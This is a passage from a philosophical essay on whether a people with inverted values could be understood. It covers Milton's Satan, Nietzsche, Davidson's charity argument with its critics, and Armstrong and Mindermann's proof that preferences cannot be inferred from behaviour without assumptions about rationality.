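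Winch's argument about truthfulness is not a prediction of this sort. It implies that a people who spoke at random would never have had a language, rather than that their language would later break down, so "tavo" would never have been a word of praise.

### Satan's choice of evil

The people of the valley were brought up to admire cruelty. A person might instead choose to invert his values, as Satan does in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*. After losing his war against God and giving up hope of anything good, he resolves, "Evil be thou my Good."

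Philosophers have used this line to test a doctrine called the guise of the good, which holds that anyone who desires something, or acts for a reason, must see some good in what they desire or do. Kirwin (2023), in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, finds versions of it in Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant. If the doctrine is true, nobody can pursue evil simply as evil, and Satan's resolution looks like nonsense.

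The British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accepted the doctrine but thought Satan made sense. In *Intention* (1957), she argues that we can keep asking a person what the good of something is until he describes it in a way that shows why he wants it. If Satan says the good of it is that it's bad, we can ask what the good of that is, and he might answer that goodness is impotent, slavish and inglorious. The good of making evil his good is then, in Anscombe's words, "my intact liberty in the unsubmissiveness of my will". We can understand this because we know what it is to want freedom and hate submission. Mary Midgley, also a British philosopher, reads him in much the same way. According to Calvin Seminary's notes on her *Wickedness* (1984), she thinks Satan prizes liberty above everything else and has familiar motives. He can even see that someone might ask whether his dignity is worth more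 than his own happiness and that of all his followers.

The relativist J. David Velleman complains in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) that Anscombe has made Satan too nice. If Satan rejects goodness only for the sake of liberty and glory, he is still pursuing things he thinks good, and Velleman calls him "a rather sappy Satan". In Velleman's view, the real Satan wants what he correctly judges to be bad because it is bad.

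Velleman supports this reading by comparing desire with belief. To believe something is to accept it with the aim of getting the truth right, so nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am." One can assume it for the sake of argument, since an assumption doesn't have that aim. If desire aimed at the good as belief aims at the truth, nobody could desire something under the description "bad". But people in silly or self-destructive moods seem to do this. Velleman concludes that desire aims only at what is attainable.

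He then extends the point from desires to reasons, using the example of a man in despair who smashes his crockery. The man does it because it is worthless, and in his mood a worthless act makes sense to him. He isn't trying to feel better, and he would avoid smashing things if it struck him as a good idea, even for someone in his state.

A defender of Anscombe can reply that the man finds something fitting in the act, and that fittingness is a kind of good. Velleman can answer that this misdescribes despair. Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, sides with Anscombe but expects arguments over such examples to end in stalemate. He bases his own defence on a general theory that goodness is the fulfilment of a thing's natural tendencies. Real cases can be just as hard to settle. *The Guise of the Bad in Augustine's Pear* recounts how Augustine looked back on stealing pears, which he and his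 friends fed to pigs, and could find nothing he had wanted from the theft except the wrongdoing. Yet elsewhere in his *Confessions* he says that he would not have done it alone, and that he may have been enjoying a counterfeit of freedom, which sounds like Anscombe's Satan.

On both readings, Satan differs from the people in the valley. On Velleman's account, Satan agrees with us about which things are evil and has reversed only what he pursues. If he spoke the strangers' language as the interpreter first learned it, he would call cruelty "neshi" and set out to be cruel. On Anscombe's account, he still values liberty and glory, as many people do. The strangers call cruelty "tavo" and mean it as praise, and they are not defying anyone. We can understand Satan's choice as a rebellion against values he already has, but we can't explain the strangers this way because they have only ever held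 inverted values.

Milton's Hell doesn't invert every value either. His devils debate in council, agree on a plan and keep to it. When Satan volunteers for the dangerous journey to Eden, they praise him for risking his own safety for everyone else's. Milton comments that "neither do the spirits damned lose all their virtue".

### Nietzsche's revaluation

The German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche argued that a reversal of values had already taken place in Europe. According to *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), ancient nobles called themselves "good", meaning powerful, proud and happy, and called common people "bad", meaning low. The weak resented the nobles but could not fight back, so they took revenge by changing the values. They called the nobles "evil" and called people like themselves, who were poor, humble and harmless, "good". Nietzsche thought that Christianity had made this morality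 dominant.

Nietzsche's history is speculative and relies heavily on the origins of words, but it can show that a large reversal of values is intelligible even if it never happened as he describes. It is easy to follow partly because he supplies a motive. The weak want power and cannot have it, so we can see why they would condemn the powerful. It also helps that the weak often rename conduct rather than simply changing their verdict on it. In Nietzsche's account, they call their inability to take revenge "forgiveness" and their cowardice "patience". Readers on either side can recognise the conduct the other side is describing, as with "thrifty" and "stingy".

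Much also stays the same. Both moralities have words of praise and blame, and people who live up to their standards. Nietzsche's nobles were considerate, loyal and self-controlled among themselves and behaved like beasts of prey only among strangers, so even they resemble the raiders more than the people of the valley.

Nietzsche wanted a further revaluation, against Christian morality. He attacked pity and humility, and in *The Antichrist* (written in 1888) he defined the good as whatever increases the feeling of power. But he did not propose to praise everything that Christians condemn. In *Daybreak* (1881), he wrote that only a fool would deny that many acts people call immoral ought to be avoided, or that many they call moral ought to be done, though he thought the reasons should be different. He also still treated honesty as a virtue, and one of his main complaints about Christian moralists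 was that they lied to themselves.

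## Davidson's argument that understanding requires shared values

The interpreter could recognise praise in the valley only because its people still rewarded fairly and taught honestly. Donald Davidson argued on different grounds for the more general claim that we cannot understand anyone, on any subject, without finding that they share many of our values. He made this argument in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) and "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), both collected in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). He uses "evaluation" for any attitude for or against something, so wanting a drink and thinking that murder is wrong are both evaluations.

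Davidson does not number his premises, but they amount to these:

1. What a person believes, wants and means is what the best interpretation would take him to believe, want and mean.
2. An interpreter can ascribe these attitudes only if she finds the person largely coherent, and takes him to respond to the world much as she does.
3. Both requirements apply to desires and values as well as to beliefs.
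4. So anyone we can interpret shares many of our values.
5. Two people disagree about the value of something only if they have the same thing in mind and share criteria for judging it.
6. So disagreement about values presupposes agreement about values.

Many philosophers reject premise 1 because they think people have their beliefs and desires whether or not anyone could ever work them out. Davidson answers that we have no other idea of what beliefs and desires are "really" like to contrast with the best interpretation. Without premise 1, the argument would show at most that we could never find out that a people had wholly alien values, even if they did. In *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Hallvard Lillehammer grants Davidson the premise and asks what follows from it, and most of the objections below can also be made while granting it.

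### Starting from preferences

When the interpreter worked out "orum", she began with the sentences that speakers held true. In these later essays, Davidson has her begin with preferences, recording which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true. She can do this before she knows what either sentence means. Davidson thinks desire is in one way more basic than belief, because someone who knows enough about a person's desires can work out his beliefs, but not the other way round.

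Davidson gives the example of a man who wants to see into the next valley and can climb either of two mountains. The first is easy to climb but may not give him the view, while the second is hard but certain to give it. The best outcome for him is to climb the easy mountain and get the view, and the worst is to climb it and be disappointed. If he values climbing the hard mountain exactly midway between these outcomes, he will choose the easy one whenever he thinks his chance of a view there is better than even. Someone who knows how he values the outcomes can therefore learn from his choice what he believes about that chance.

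But this takes for granted that the interpreter already knows he is thinking about mountains and views. Davidson therefore uses a version of decision theory by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which needs only preferences between sentences. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a sentence is roughly how welcome it would be to learn that it was true. "Tomorrow it will snow or it won't" scores zero, since it is no news to anybody. For any sentence S, this zero is also the average of the desirability of S and the desirability of its negation, each weighted by its probability:

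P(S) × des(S) + P(not-S) × des(not-S) = 0

Davidson supposes that he would be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. Both can be given a score of 1. He would be far more upset to learn that there will be a war than that he won't find a quarter, so the formula implies that he thinks peace is far more likely than finding a quarter. If war scores −999, he gives peace a probability of 0.999. If not finding a quarter scores −1/999, he gives finding one a probability of 0.001.

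To apply the formula, the interpreter has to know which sentence is the negation of which. Davidson shows that she could discover this too, since nobody prefers both a sentence and its negation to a sentence that is bound to be true. By looking for patterns of preference that fit this rule, she can identify an expression meaning "not both" and use it to define "not", "and", "or" and "if". She then connects the remaining sentences with the speaker's surroundings, as she did with "orum".

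Davidson acknowledges that nobody learns a language this way. He describes the procedure to show that an interpreter has to work out a person's beliefs, desires and meanings together. The procedure assumes that the interpreter can tell which of two options the person prefers, although reversed desires might fit the same conduct.

### Coherence and correspondence

The principle of charity, as Davidson came to understand it, contains two principles. One of them, coherence, requires the interpreter to find a person's attitudes largely consistent. In Lillehammer's example, Andy cannot think that Harry is a bachelor unless he also thinks that Harry is a man and not married. Preferences have to fit together as well. Suppose one of the strangers chooses eel over crab, crab over mussels, and then mussels over eel. The interpreter will suspect that he has changed his mind, or that the second eel was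 not as fresh as the first. She will believe that his preferences are circular only if every such explanation fails.

The principle of correspondence requires an interpreter to take a speaker's attitudes to be about the things that cause them, and to assume that these things affect him much as they affect her. If he accepts a sentence confidently in a downpour and hesitantly when he can barely see the drizzle, she takes it to mean that it is raining. She interprets his desires the same way. When he treads on a sea urchin, clutches his foot and shouts for help, she takes him to want the spines out. Davidson allows that other evidence may override the presumption that similar causes produce similar evaluations, but he regards this presumption as a condition of interpreting anyone correctly, not as a discovery about human beings.

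The argument about values depends mainly on correspondence. A man who cared only about cruelty might have coherent preferences, ranking every state of affairs by how much suffering it contained and choosing sensible means to increase suffering. Coherence alone would give the interpreter no reason to doubt that she had understood him.

Correspondence may require less than it seems to. Lillehammer points out that two people can share a desire in two senses. Harry and Andy may each want pickled eels for himself, or they may both want Harry to have them. Two hungry men in a boat with one fish are fighting because they share a desire in the first sense. The stranger with the sea urchin wants his own pain to stop, as the interpreter would, but he may be delighted when his neighbour treads on one. An interpreter can find many shared desires of this self-regarding kind without finding anything that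 looks like a shared morality.

### Disagreement and convergence

Davidson observes that people may shout and throw rocks at each other without disagreeing about anything. They disagree only if there is a proposition that one accepts and the other rejects. Before we can say that two people disagree about the worth of an action, we must establish that they have the same action in mind, and the same aspects of it. He thinks that the evidence we use to establish this will also reveal the criteria they share, and that these criteria determine who is right. He concludes that if we cannot trace an apparent difference in values to anyone's ignorance or confusion, the difference is not genuine and we have interpreted someone badly.

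Davidson infers that people would come to agree on their basic values if they had all the other facts straight and fully understood one another. They would not all behave alike, because he accepts that what is right varies with the circumstances, and he says that any sane person is a relativist to that extent. He also denies that people's agreement on something makes it true. In his view, a background of agreement allows us to make sense of a common standard by which either party might be wrong.

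### Cooper, Hurley and Myers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists David Cooper (1978) and Robert Myers (2004) among those who hold that Davidson's argument applies to moral concepts as it does to concepts like "tree". If a people seem to be wrong about nearly every tree, we should suspect that we have mistranslated their word for trees. Similarly, if they seem to be wrong about what is right in nearly every case, we should suspect that we have mistranslated their word for "right". Deep and widespread moral disagreement would then be impossible, and descriptive relativism would be false.

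According to Lillehammer, Myers also deals with two obvious difficulties. Myers considers how Davidson could allow for values that seem to give different people different reasons, as when a father has a special reason to rescue his own child. He also considers how a person whose attitudes are rational on the whole might have a desire that looks worthless or absurd by itself.

Susan Hurley's *Natural Reasons* (1989) goes further than either, and applies the approach to political and legal reasoning as well as to ethics. In a passage that Lillehammer quotes, she says that shared values operate "at the level of pro tanto intelligibility, not correctness". "Pro tanto" means "as far as it goes". Suppose two of the strangers argue over whether a girl should report her brother for stealing a net. One says she should, because the owner will go hungry without it. The other says she shouldn't, because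 he is her brother. On Hurley's view, the interpreter can understand the argument without knowing who is right, but only if she accepts that hunger and kinship are the right terms in which to describe the problem. This is a more plausible requirement than agreement about what the girl should do, and it leaves plenty of room for disagreement. It also explains why the valley is so baffling. Its people say that burning the puppy was tavo because it suffered, but the interpreter thinks that reason counts entirely the other way.

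### What becomes of the inverted tribe

Davidson's essays suggest two different accounts of the valley. He thinks we learn words such as "good", "wrong" and "brave" the same way we learn "rain" and "lion", by noticing what people apply them to. If some speakers use such a word very differently from us, we may decide that they mean something else by it. On this account, the interpreter would translate "tavo" as "wrong".

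But that translation makes the strangers deliberate wrongdoers whose attitudes look incoherent. If she translates "tavo" as "right", they become coherent again, but the same puppy's cries lead her to condemn and them to approve. The conflict between the role of "tavo" and its extension is therefore also a conflict between the two halves of charity. Register (2006), who defends moral realism on Davidsonian grounds in *Donald Davidson and Moral Realism*, gives a reason to favour "right". He argues that judgements using thin concepts are bound up with intentions, and those using thick concepts with desires. If that is correct, the strangers' readiness to do whatever they call tavo counts heavily in favour of translating it as "right". Davidson allows for trade-offs between equally plausible interpretations, and says that in such cases there may be no single correct one.

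Davidson goes further and says that creatures nobody could understand in terms of our beliefs and values have nothing that we would call thoughts, and so no radically different thoughts either. An interpreter should be slow to reach this conclusion. Davidson himself repeats a story from the travel writer Bruce Chatwin, in which Darwin took the natives of Patagonia for brutes who communicated in grunts, and the missionary Thomas Bridges later discovered how large and intricate their vocabulary was.

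In any case, the verdict does not apply to the people of the valley. They talk sensibly about canoes, wells and slavers. They want to eat, they take the spines out of their feet, and they know that the puppy is in pain. Premise 4 requires them to share many of our values, and by Davidson's broad standard of what counts as a value, they do. The argument does rule out a people who reverse all our preferences, even the one for dry bedding, but a people who only admire what we condemn and condemn what we admire might still have enough in common with us to be understood.

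### Is "wrong" like "tree" or like "amusing"?

To rule out a people like that, one would have to show that charity applies to moral words as strictly as it does to words like "tree". The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, by the American philosopher Chris Gowans, describes a reason to doubt that it does, which is that moral words may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". "Tree" is a descriptive word that we apply by looking, so a people who seem wrong about most trees are probably talking about something else. "Amusing" concerns how people react to the world, and people laugh at very different things. If the interpreter found that the strangers seldom laughed at what she found funny, she would not conclude that she had mistranslated their word for "amusing".

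Jesse Prinz, an American philosopher, holds a theory that fits this comparison well. He thinks an action is wrong, relative to an observer, if the observer has a sentiment of disapproval towards it. An interpreter who accepted his theory could identify "neshi" as a word of condemnation by the emotions that go with it, just as she could identify a word for "amusing" by the laughter. She need not share any of the strangers' opinions about which acts are neshi. Prinz uses the theory to defend relativism, since different people may have opposite sentiments about the same act.

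Davidson thought that his argument applied to every subject, including values. He says that red things tend to cause us to believe that they are red, and precious things tend to cause us to prize them. He adds that evaluative words stand for concepts, and that a person has a concept only if he can misapply it by his own criteria. A man who could say "cruel" whenever he felt like it and never be mistaken would not have the concept of cruelty. This is a good point, but it shows only that the strangers need criteria of their own. The people of the valley have some, and could admit that an act they had praised was not really tavo because the victim had felt nothing.

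Davidson's defenders would do better to ask how the interpreter recognises laughter. Bared teeth and a repeated noise might express amusement, fear or a threat. If the strangers made the noise only when someone had hurt them or a relative had died, she would probably decide that they were crying. To identify laughter, she needs them to laugh at some of the things we laugh at, though no particular joke has to be among them. The same goes for anger and guilt, on which Prinz relies. So even if "neshi" is like "amusing", she will need some agreement about what provokes disapproval, but much less than she needs about trees.

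A related doubt is that desires seem to depend on one another less than beliefs do. A belief that a certain plant cures a disease depends on many other beliefs about plants, diseases and cures, but a man can like pickled eels without liking anything else in particular. Lillehammer remarks that some tastes of this kind seem rationally arbitrary, so it is odd to suppose that they are correct because interpretation has revealed them. Engel (2017), in *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons*, examines whether Davidson's holism, the view that we can interpret desires only as parts of a larger pattern, is enough to make values objective. He concludes that even if the argument worked, it would not establish genuine moral realism.

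### Mistakes that anyone might have made

Critics of Premise 2 say that an interpreter should aim to make people understandable rather than right. In 1973 the American philosopher Richard Grandy proposed the principle of humanity, under which she should interpret a person so that the connections between his beliefs, his desires and the world are as similar as possible to her own. In one of Grandy's examples, a guest arriving at a party says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man he can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it and is not a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where the guest cannot see him. Taking the guest to mean the man in the garden would make his remark true, but it is much more sensible to take him to mean the man in front of him and to be wrong.

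Davidson did not object to this. He writes that the easiest errors to allow for in other people are those we might have made ourselves in their position. For beliefs, the two principles therefore seldom lead to different results.

Grandy's principle of humanity seems to permit much more disagreement about values. If the interpreter had grown up in the valley among people who applauded traitors, she might have come to applaud them too, and in that sense she can understand how a child there acquires such values. But she still doesn't know what the adults find admirable in treachery, and upbringing can hardly explain why people there began to teach it. The principle does not specify how much of this she needs to understand.

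David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, deals with the problem by assuming some agreement at a deeper level. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how the parts of his body would behave in other circumstances, and asks how we could work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from these facts. One of his rules, which he also calls a principle of charity, is to give Karl the beliefs and desires that we would have had in his place. Another is that these should make sense of what Karl does. The first rule presupposes that Karl shares our basic values and our basic way of learning from experience, so that the differences come from his evidence and training. In the valley, Lewis would have us look for a history that could turn someone with our basic values into an admirer of treachery. His account therefore offers doubtful support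 to anyone who hopes to replace agreement with understandable error, since it makes an error in values understandable only if there is agreement underneath it. A sceptic could fairly object that the physical facts about Karl don't guarantee that he shares our basic values.

Lewis nevertheless came to doubt Davidson's kind of argument. Lillehammer reports that in 1989 Lewis called a Davidsonian account of how mind and value are connected "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true". This is only a verdict, but the suspicion behind it is easy to share. Two torturers who interpreted each other charitably would each find that the other largely shared his values. If charity guaranteed that such shared values were correct, both would be entitled to think that cruelty was good.

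Davidson could reply that we must be able to interpret the torturers too, so they must also share many values with us. However, shared values do not necessarily carry over from one pair of people to another. One torturer may share half his values with us and half with a second torturer, who shares few with us. Premise 4 limits this, since the second torturer must share enough values with us for us to understand him. But the required overlap may be small and may not include his love of cruelty.

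### Replies that accept the argument

One can also accept Davidson's conclusion but deny that it matters much to relativism. Gowans points out that the argument may apply only to very basic evaluations, so people could still disagree substantially about everything else. A relativist could then concede that all peoples share a few values and still hold that the truth about polygamy or revenge is relative to a group's standards.

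Carol Rovane, by contrast, does not think that relativism is a response to disagreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. On her view, there are separate moral worlds, and a judgement made in one can neither contradict nor support a judgement made in another. If so, premises 5 and 6 do not affect her view, because people in different worlds have nothing to disagree about. Premise 4 is more of a threat, because if anyone we can interpret must share many of our values, it is hard to see how their values could be completely cut off from ours. But Rovane claims separate worlds only for morality, not for natural science, and the values we share with everyone we can interpret might all lie outside morality.

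### How small the shared core may be

Davidson says that enlightened people would converge on "basic" values. Lillehammer takes these to be the values most central to interpreting anyone, and he finds two ways of reading the claim. On the first, it only repeats that people cannot disagree about values unless they already agree about some. He finds this plausible but not very comforting, since communists, liberals, libertarians and the Taliban all believe in justice, and this does little to resolve their conflicts.

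On the more ambitious reading, enlightened people would also come to agree about values that are not basic. Lillehammer finds an argument for this in Davidson's remarks about shared criteria. To have a concept such as justice, a person must accept certain criteria for applying it. If two people seem to disagree about whether something is just, either they have different concepts or at least one of them is mistaken about whether it meets the criteria. If meeting the criteria is an ordinary matter of fact, people who know all the ordinary facts will agree. The argument assumes that shared criteria fix the subject of a moral judgement, which is false on some theories of what moral words refer to. Lillehammer doesn't need to question this assumption, because he thinks the argument fails in three other places.

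The criteria may themselves be evaluative. Even if everyone agrees that whether to compliment a man depends partly on whether it will do him good, someone could know all the ordinary facts about him and still be unsure what would do him good. Two criteria may also conflict, and there may be more than one reasonable way to weigh them.

Davidson accepts that people sometimes have to extend a concept to cases its criteria never covered. He thinks there may be no truth about whether a man was brave if he died without ever facing danger, since we have never had to make up our minds about such cases. He says the same of very difficult or unusual moral problems. Lillehammer replies that difficult problems need not be unusual. People have long argued about abortion and income tax and have proposed plenty of criteria, but they have not agreed.

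Competent speakers may disagree about the criteria themselves. Suppose two elders are dividing a catch. One thinks a just division gives every household the same, and the other thinks it gives most to those who did the fishing. Lillehammer argues that even if they have two different concepts, and so are not really disagreeing about justice, the problem remains, because they still have to divide the fish and must decide which concept should guide them. That decision is also evaluative, and both elders may be reasonable and well informed.

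A defender of Davidson could insist that one of the elders has reasoned badly, even if nobody can say which. Lillehammer's argument does not rule this out. But the burden of proof is on Davidson, since he claimed that enlightened people would agree, and his argument does not establish that any of the elders has made a mistake.

Lillehammer thinks the claim is most plausible for values of coherence, such as following elementary logic, suiting one's actions to one's aims, taking all the available evidence into account, and acting on one's best judgement. A creature that disregarded these entirely would not be reasoning or acting at all. They apply whatever one is thinking about, and even the torturers must mostly respect them. Davidson gives some evidence for this modest reading in "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values", an essay in the same book, where he writes that issues of fairness,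 justice and social welfare "play no favored role" when we work out what other people want. This seems right, since an interpreter can tell that a man wants water without deciding whether he is entitled to it.

The shared core must contain more than consistency, because correspondence also matters. Lillehammer agrees that two people could not disagree about everything they value and still communicate. But he argues that it doesn't follow that they must share any particular value apart from these formal ones. A committee may need a quorum of twelve without needing any particular member to attend. Similarly, the interpreter may need to find a great many familiar preferences in the strangers, such as preferences for food, warmth, company or freedom from pain, without needing to find any particular one. Davidson makes a similar point when he says that the limits on disagreement are vague and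 do not single out particular attitudes.

The argument therefore supports the claim that interpretation requires extensive agreement, though most of that agreement can be about ordinary things. Consistency comes closest to being a value that everyone must share, but people need only respect it most of the time. No moral value has the same status. If the people of the valley are logical, get hungry and dislike being wet, the interpreter may be able to understand their conversation, including their explanation that the puppy was tavo because it suffered. To conclude that they cannot be praising cruelty morally, Cooper has to show that moral concepts in particular have criteria that cruelty could not meet. This does not follow from the general conditions for interpreting people.

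## Why behaviour alone cannot show which way values point

Davidson's interpreter starts from a record of what a man prefers, which she would most obviously compile by watching what he chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that she can infer his preferences from his choices only if she already assumes something about how good he is at getting what he wants. They were studying machines that infer human preferences from behaviour, but the result applies equally to an interpreter watching people divide fish.

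### Reward functions and planners

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to get the highest score it can. The score comes from a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a number for how much the agent values it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and works back to the reward function they seem to have.

A reward function doesn't produce conduct by itself. People forget things, misjudge risks and give in to temptation, so two people with the same values may behave quite differently. Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever turns an agent's values into conduct, including all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner, and π the agent's policy, meaning what the agent does in every possible situation, then

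p(R) = π

Suppose the interpreter has watched a man for so long that she knows his whole policy and can predict everything he does. She still cannot tell what he values, because his policy depends on two unknowns, his reward function and the planner that turns it into action. Any reward function fits the policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the same conduct. The proof takes one line, although a planner that ignores the man's values is a silly one.

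A more troubling solution keeps his values connected to his conduct and reverses both. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If p makes a man good at getting what he values, −p makes him equally good at getting the opposite of what he values. A man who likes sharing and usually manages to do it will divide his fish in exactly the same way as a man who hates sharing and usually fails to avoid it.

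The inverted tribe behaved cruelly, but here the conduct can be ordinary. The old man who says "tavo" when a woman shares her catch might oppose both sharing and praising it, yet be unable to stop himself doing either. The interpreter could equally redescribe the people who burn puppies as kind people who never manage to be kind. She loses polarity of role as well as polarity of object. She identified "tavo" as praise partly because people bring gifts to anyone they call tavo, and those gifts are evidence of praise only if people generally give gifts to those they want to please.

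### Helping nine times in ten

Suppose a woman in the village often has the chance either to help a neighbour or to harm him, and she helps 90% of the time. A standard model of imperfect choice gives the probability that she helps as

P(help) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × d))

Here d is the value she places on helping minus the value she places on harming, and b measures how her choices depend on her values. If b is large and positive, she nearly always does what she values more. If b is zero, she is equally likely to help or harm, and if it is negative, she tends to do what she values less.

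With b = 1 and d = 2.197, exp(−2.197) is about 0.111, so P(help) is 1/1.111, or 0.9. With b = −1 and d = −2.197, the minus signs cancel and P(help) is again 0.9. The formula contains b and d only as a product, so any other pair with the same product fits too.

| b | d | P(help) | The woman it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.197 | 0.9 | Values helping, and usually does what she values |
| 0.5 | 4.394 | 0.9 | Values helping twice as much, but acts on her values less reliably |
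| −1 | −2.197 | 0.9 | Values harming, and usually does the opposite of what she values |
| −0.5 | −4.394 | 0.9 | Values harming twice as much, but goes wrong less reliably |

More observations of the same kind don't help. Suppose she helps on the next nine occasions and harms on the tenth. The probability of that sequence is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.039, whether b is 1 or −1. An interpreter who began by thinking the first hypothesis a thousand times likelier than the second will still think so after ten million observations, and none of them will have supported those odds.

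Varying the situation would not show her which way the woman's values point. If helping two neighbours matters twice as much to the woman as helping one, d rises to 4.394 when two are in trouble, and with b = 1 she should help about 98.8% of the time. She should help just as often if she instead places twice as much value on harming two neighbours as on harming one, with d = −4.394 and b = −1. This makes the reversal worse than the ambiguities that researchers already knew about. Adding a constant to all of someone's rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, keeps their preferences in the same order. Other ambiguities disappear if we can watch a rational agent in enough different environments. But as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, if we don't know how rational an agent is, watching them in many environments need not settle what they value.

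Asking the woman what she values doesn't settle the matter, because her answer is part of the policy that both hypotheses already fit. If b = 1, she says "I'm glad I helped" because she values saying so. If b = −1, she says it even though she would rather have said that she was sorry. Both hypotheses also fit her oaths, confessions and diary entries. Speech is good evidence of what people value once we assume that they mostly say what they want to say, but that is already an assumption about their planner.

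Starting with Jeffrey's decision theory, as Davidson does, does not help either. If we reverse the sign of every desirability, Jeffrey's equation still holds. In Davidson's example of nuclear war, scores of −1 for peace and 999 for war give peace the same probability as his own scores of 1 and −999. Only the interpreter's record of which sentence the man would prefer to be true rules out the reversed scores, and she had to compile that record from his behaviour.

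### Why the simplest hypothesis does not win

The reversed hypothesis is about as simple as the original, although most people's first reaction is to reject it as far too complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. To turn a program for a person's planner and reward function into one for the reversed pair, a programmer only has to add a short instruction that puts a minus sign in front of each. The instruction is the same length however complicated the person is. Adding it to the reversed pair's program gives back the original, so neither is inherently simpler.

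The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible hypothesis takes one character and its rivals take millions. The paper therefore restricts the claim to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations like reversing a sign are short. It concedes that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Counting running time as well as length makes no difference.

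Preferring simpler hypotheses may even lead us to ones that nobody would accept. The woman might value nothing and just behave as she does. She might value doing exactly what she does at every moment, so that she has never made a mistake, or doing anything else, so that she has never done anything right. Each of these needs little more than a description of her conduct. A believable account also has to separate her values from her errors, and the errors are complicated. In one experiment cited in the paper, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a buyer's values would have to say how much of what she paid was due to the number and how much to her liking for chocolate. This part of the argument is informal, and the paper presents its conclusion as a conjecture,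 but the reversal doesn't depend on it.

Simplicity becomes more useful if the interpreter can take one value for granted. Suppose she assumes that the man who trod on a sea urchin wants the spines out of his foot. He takes them out, so his planner is working in the right direction in this case. It could still run backwards wherever other people's welfare is involved, but that hypothesis needs an extra clause to say where the planner changes direction, so Occam's razor now counts against it. This isn't decisive, because real people do have failings confined to one part of life.

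### A discovery, a definition or a choice?

Anyone who only wants to predict what people will do can ignore the problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, notes that if two theories make all the same predictions, no evidence will change their relative probability, and we can predict equally well with either. The problem matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help, because a machine that accepted b = 1 would help the woman to help her neighbours, while one that accepted b = −1 would help her to harm them. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a machine knows nothing about someone's reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the largest possible.

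So the interpreter has to assume that people mostly pursue what they value. This is weaker than Davidson's principle of charity, because it doesn't require the strangers to share any of her values. If the people who burn puppies mostly pursue what they value, they value cruelty. Charity's requirement of coherence can't replace this assumption, because a reversed set of preferences is as consistent as the original. Davidson's other requirement, that similar causes should produce similar evaluations, would settle the direction, since it implies that the man wants the spines out. She can therefore work out which way people's values point by assuming something about either their competence or what they want. If she applies the second method too freely, she will conclude that the puppy-burners are trying to be kind and failing.

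Conduct alone can't establish the assumption that people generally pursue what they value. To find out how often they do, a psychologist must first know what they value, and if her evidence is their conduct, she has already used the assumption to work that out. An interpreter may feel that she knows it from her own case, since she wants water and finds herself reaching for the jug. That is reasonable evidence about her but weaker evidence about the strangers, because she would have to assume that they resemble her in the respect she is asking about.

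The assumption may instead be part of what "wanting" means. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) considers the principle that if someone desires a thing, they will do what they believe will bring it about, and he calls it "plausibly constitutive" of believing and desiring. If he is right, a state that regularly steers a woman away from harming people can't be a desire to harm them, whether we give it a plus or a minus sign. Engineers often design a program to minimise some quantity, and they could also describe it as maximising the negative of that quantity. Nobody supposes that a second program might behave identically but want the quantity to be high and be bad at raising it.

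This seems the best answer to the reversal as a puzzle about desire, but it doesn't settle what a person values. An addict may buy heroin nine times in ten and sincerely wish he didn't. The principle allows for people like him because it only concerns how desires lead to action in general, so we can't use it to determine whether the purchase or the regret shows what he values.

People may also desire what they judge to be bad. On Velleman's reading, Milton's Satan judges that evil is bad and pursues it very efficiently. If d measured what he judged good, b would be negative for him, without contradiction. A whole people might likewise do things every day that they sincerely condemn. Even if their conduct must mostly match their desires, it need not match what they call "tavo".

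In cases like the addict's, the interpreter has to make something like a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions she needs "normative", because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They argue that people must share such assumptions without having learned them from observation, since people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. The agreement is far from complete, and they cite a 1984 study that found Americans and Indians explaining the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

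### Looking inside

The interpreter might do better if she knew what was happening inside people's heads. Chalmers contrasts two versions of radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter has to work from behaviour, while David Lewis's knows every physical fact about the person being interpreted, including those about the brain. Chalmers thinks the behavioural approach has gradually fallen out of favour. He adds a third version for computers, in which the interpreter knows a system's algorithm, its internal states and the relevant facts about its surroundings.

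In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call, which ends the hand, or fold. She has a full house of kings and tens, and can lose only if Bob has the other two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two motives rank every outcome of this hand in opposite orders, yet both explain why she called.

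If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. We could easily tell that the first version wants money and the second wants Bob, but only because the programmer had labelled one of the quantities "chance of winning". Neurons have no labels, so we would first have to find out what the states of Alice's brain stand for.

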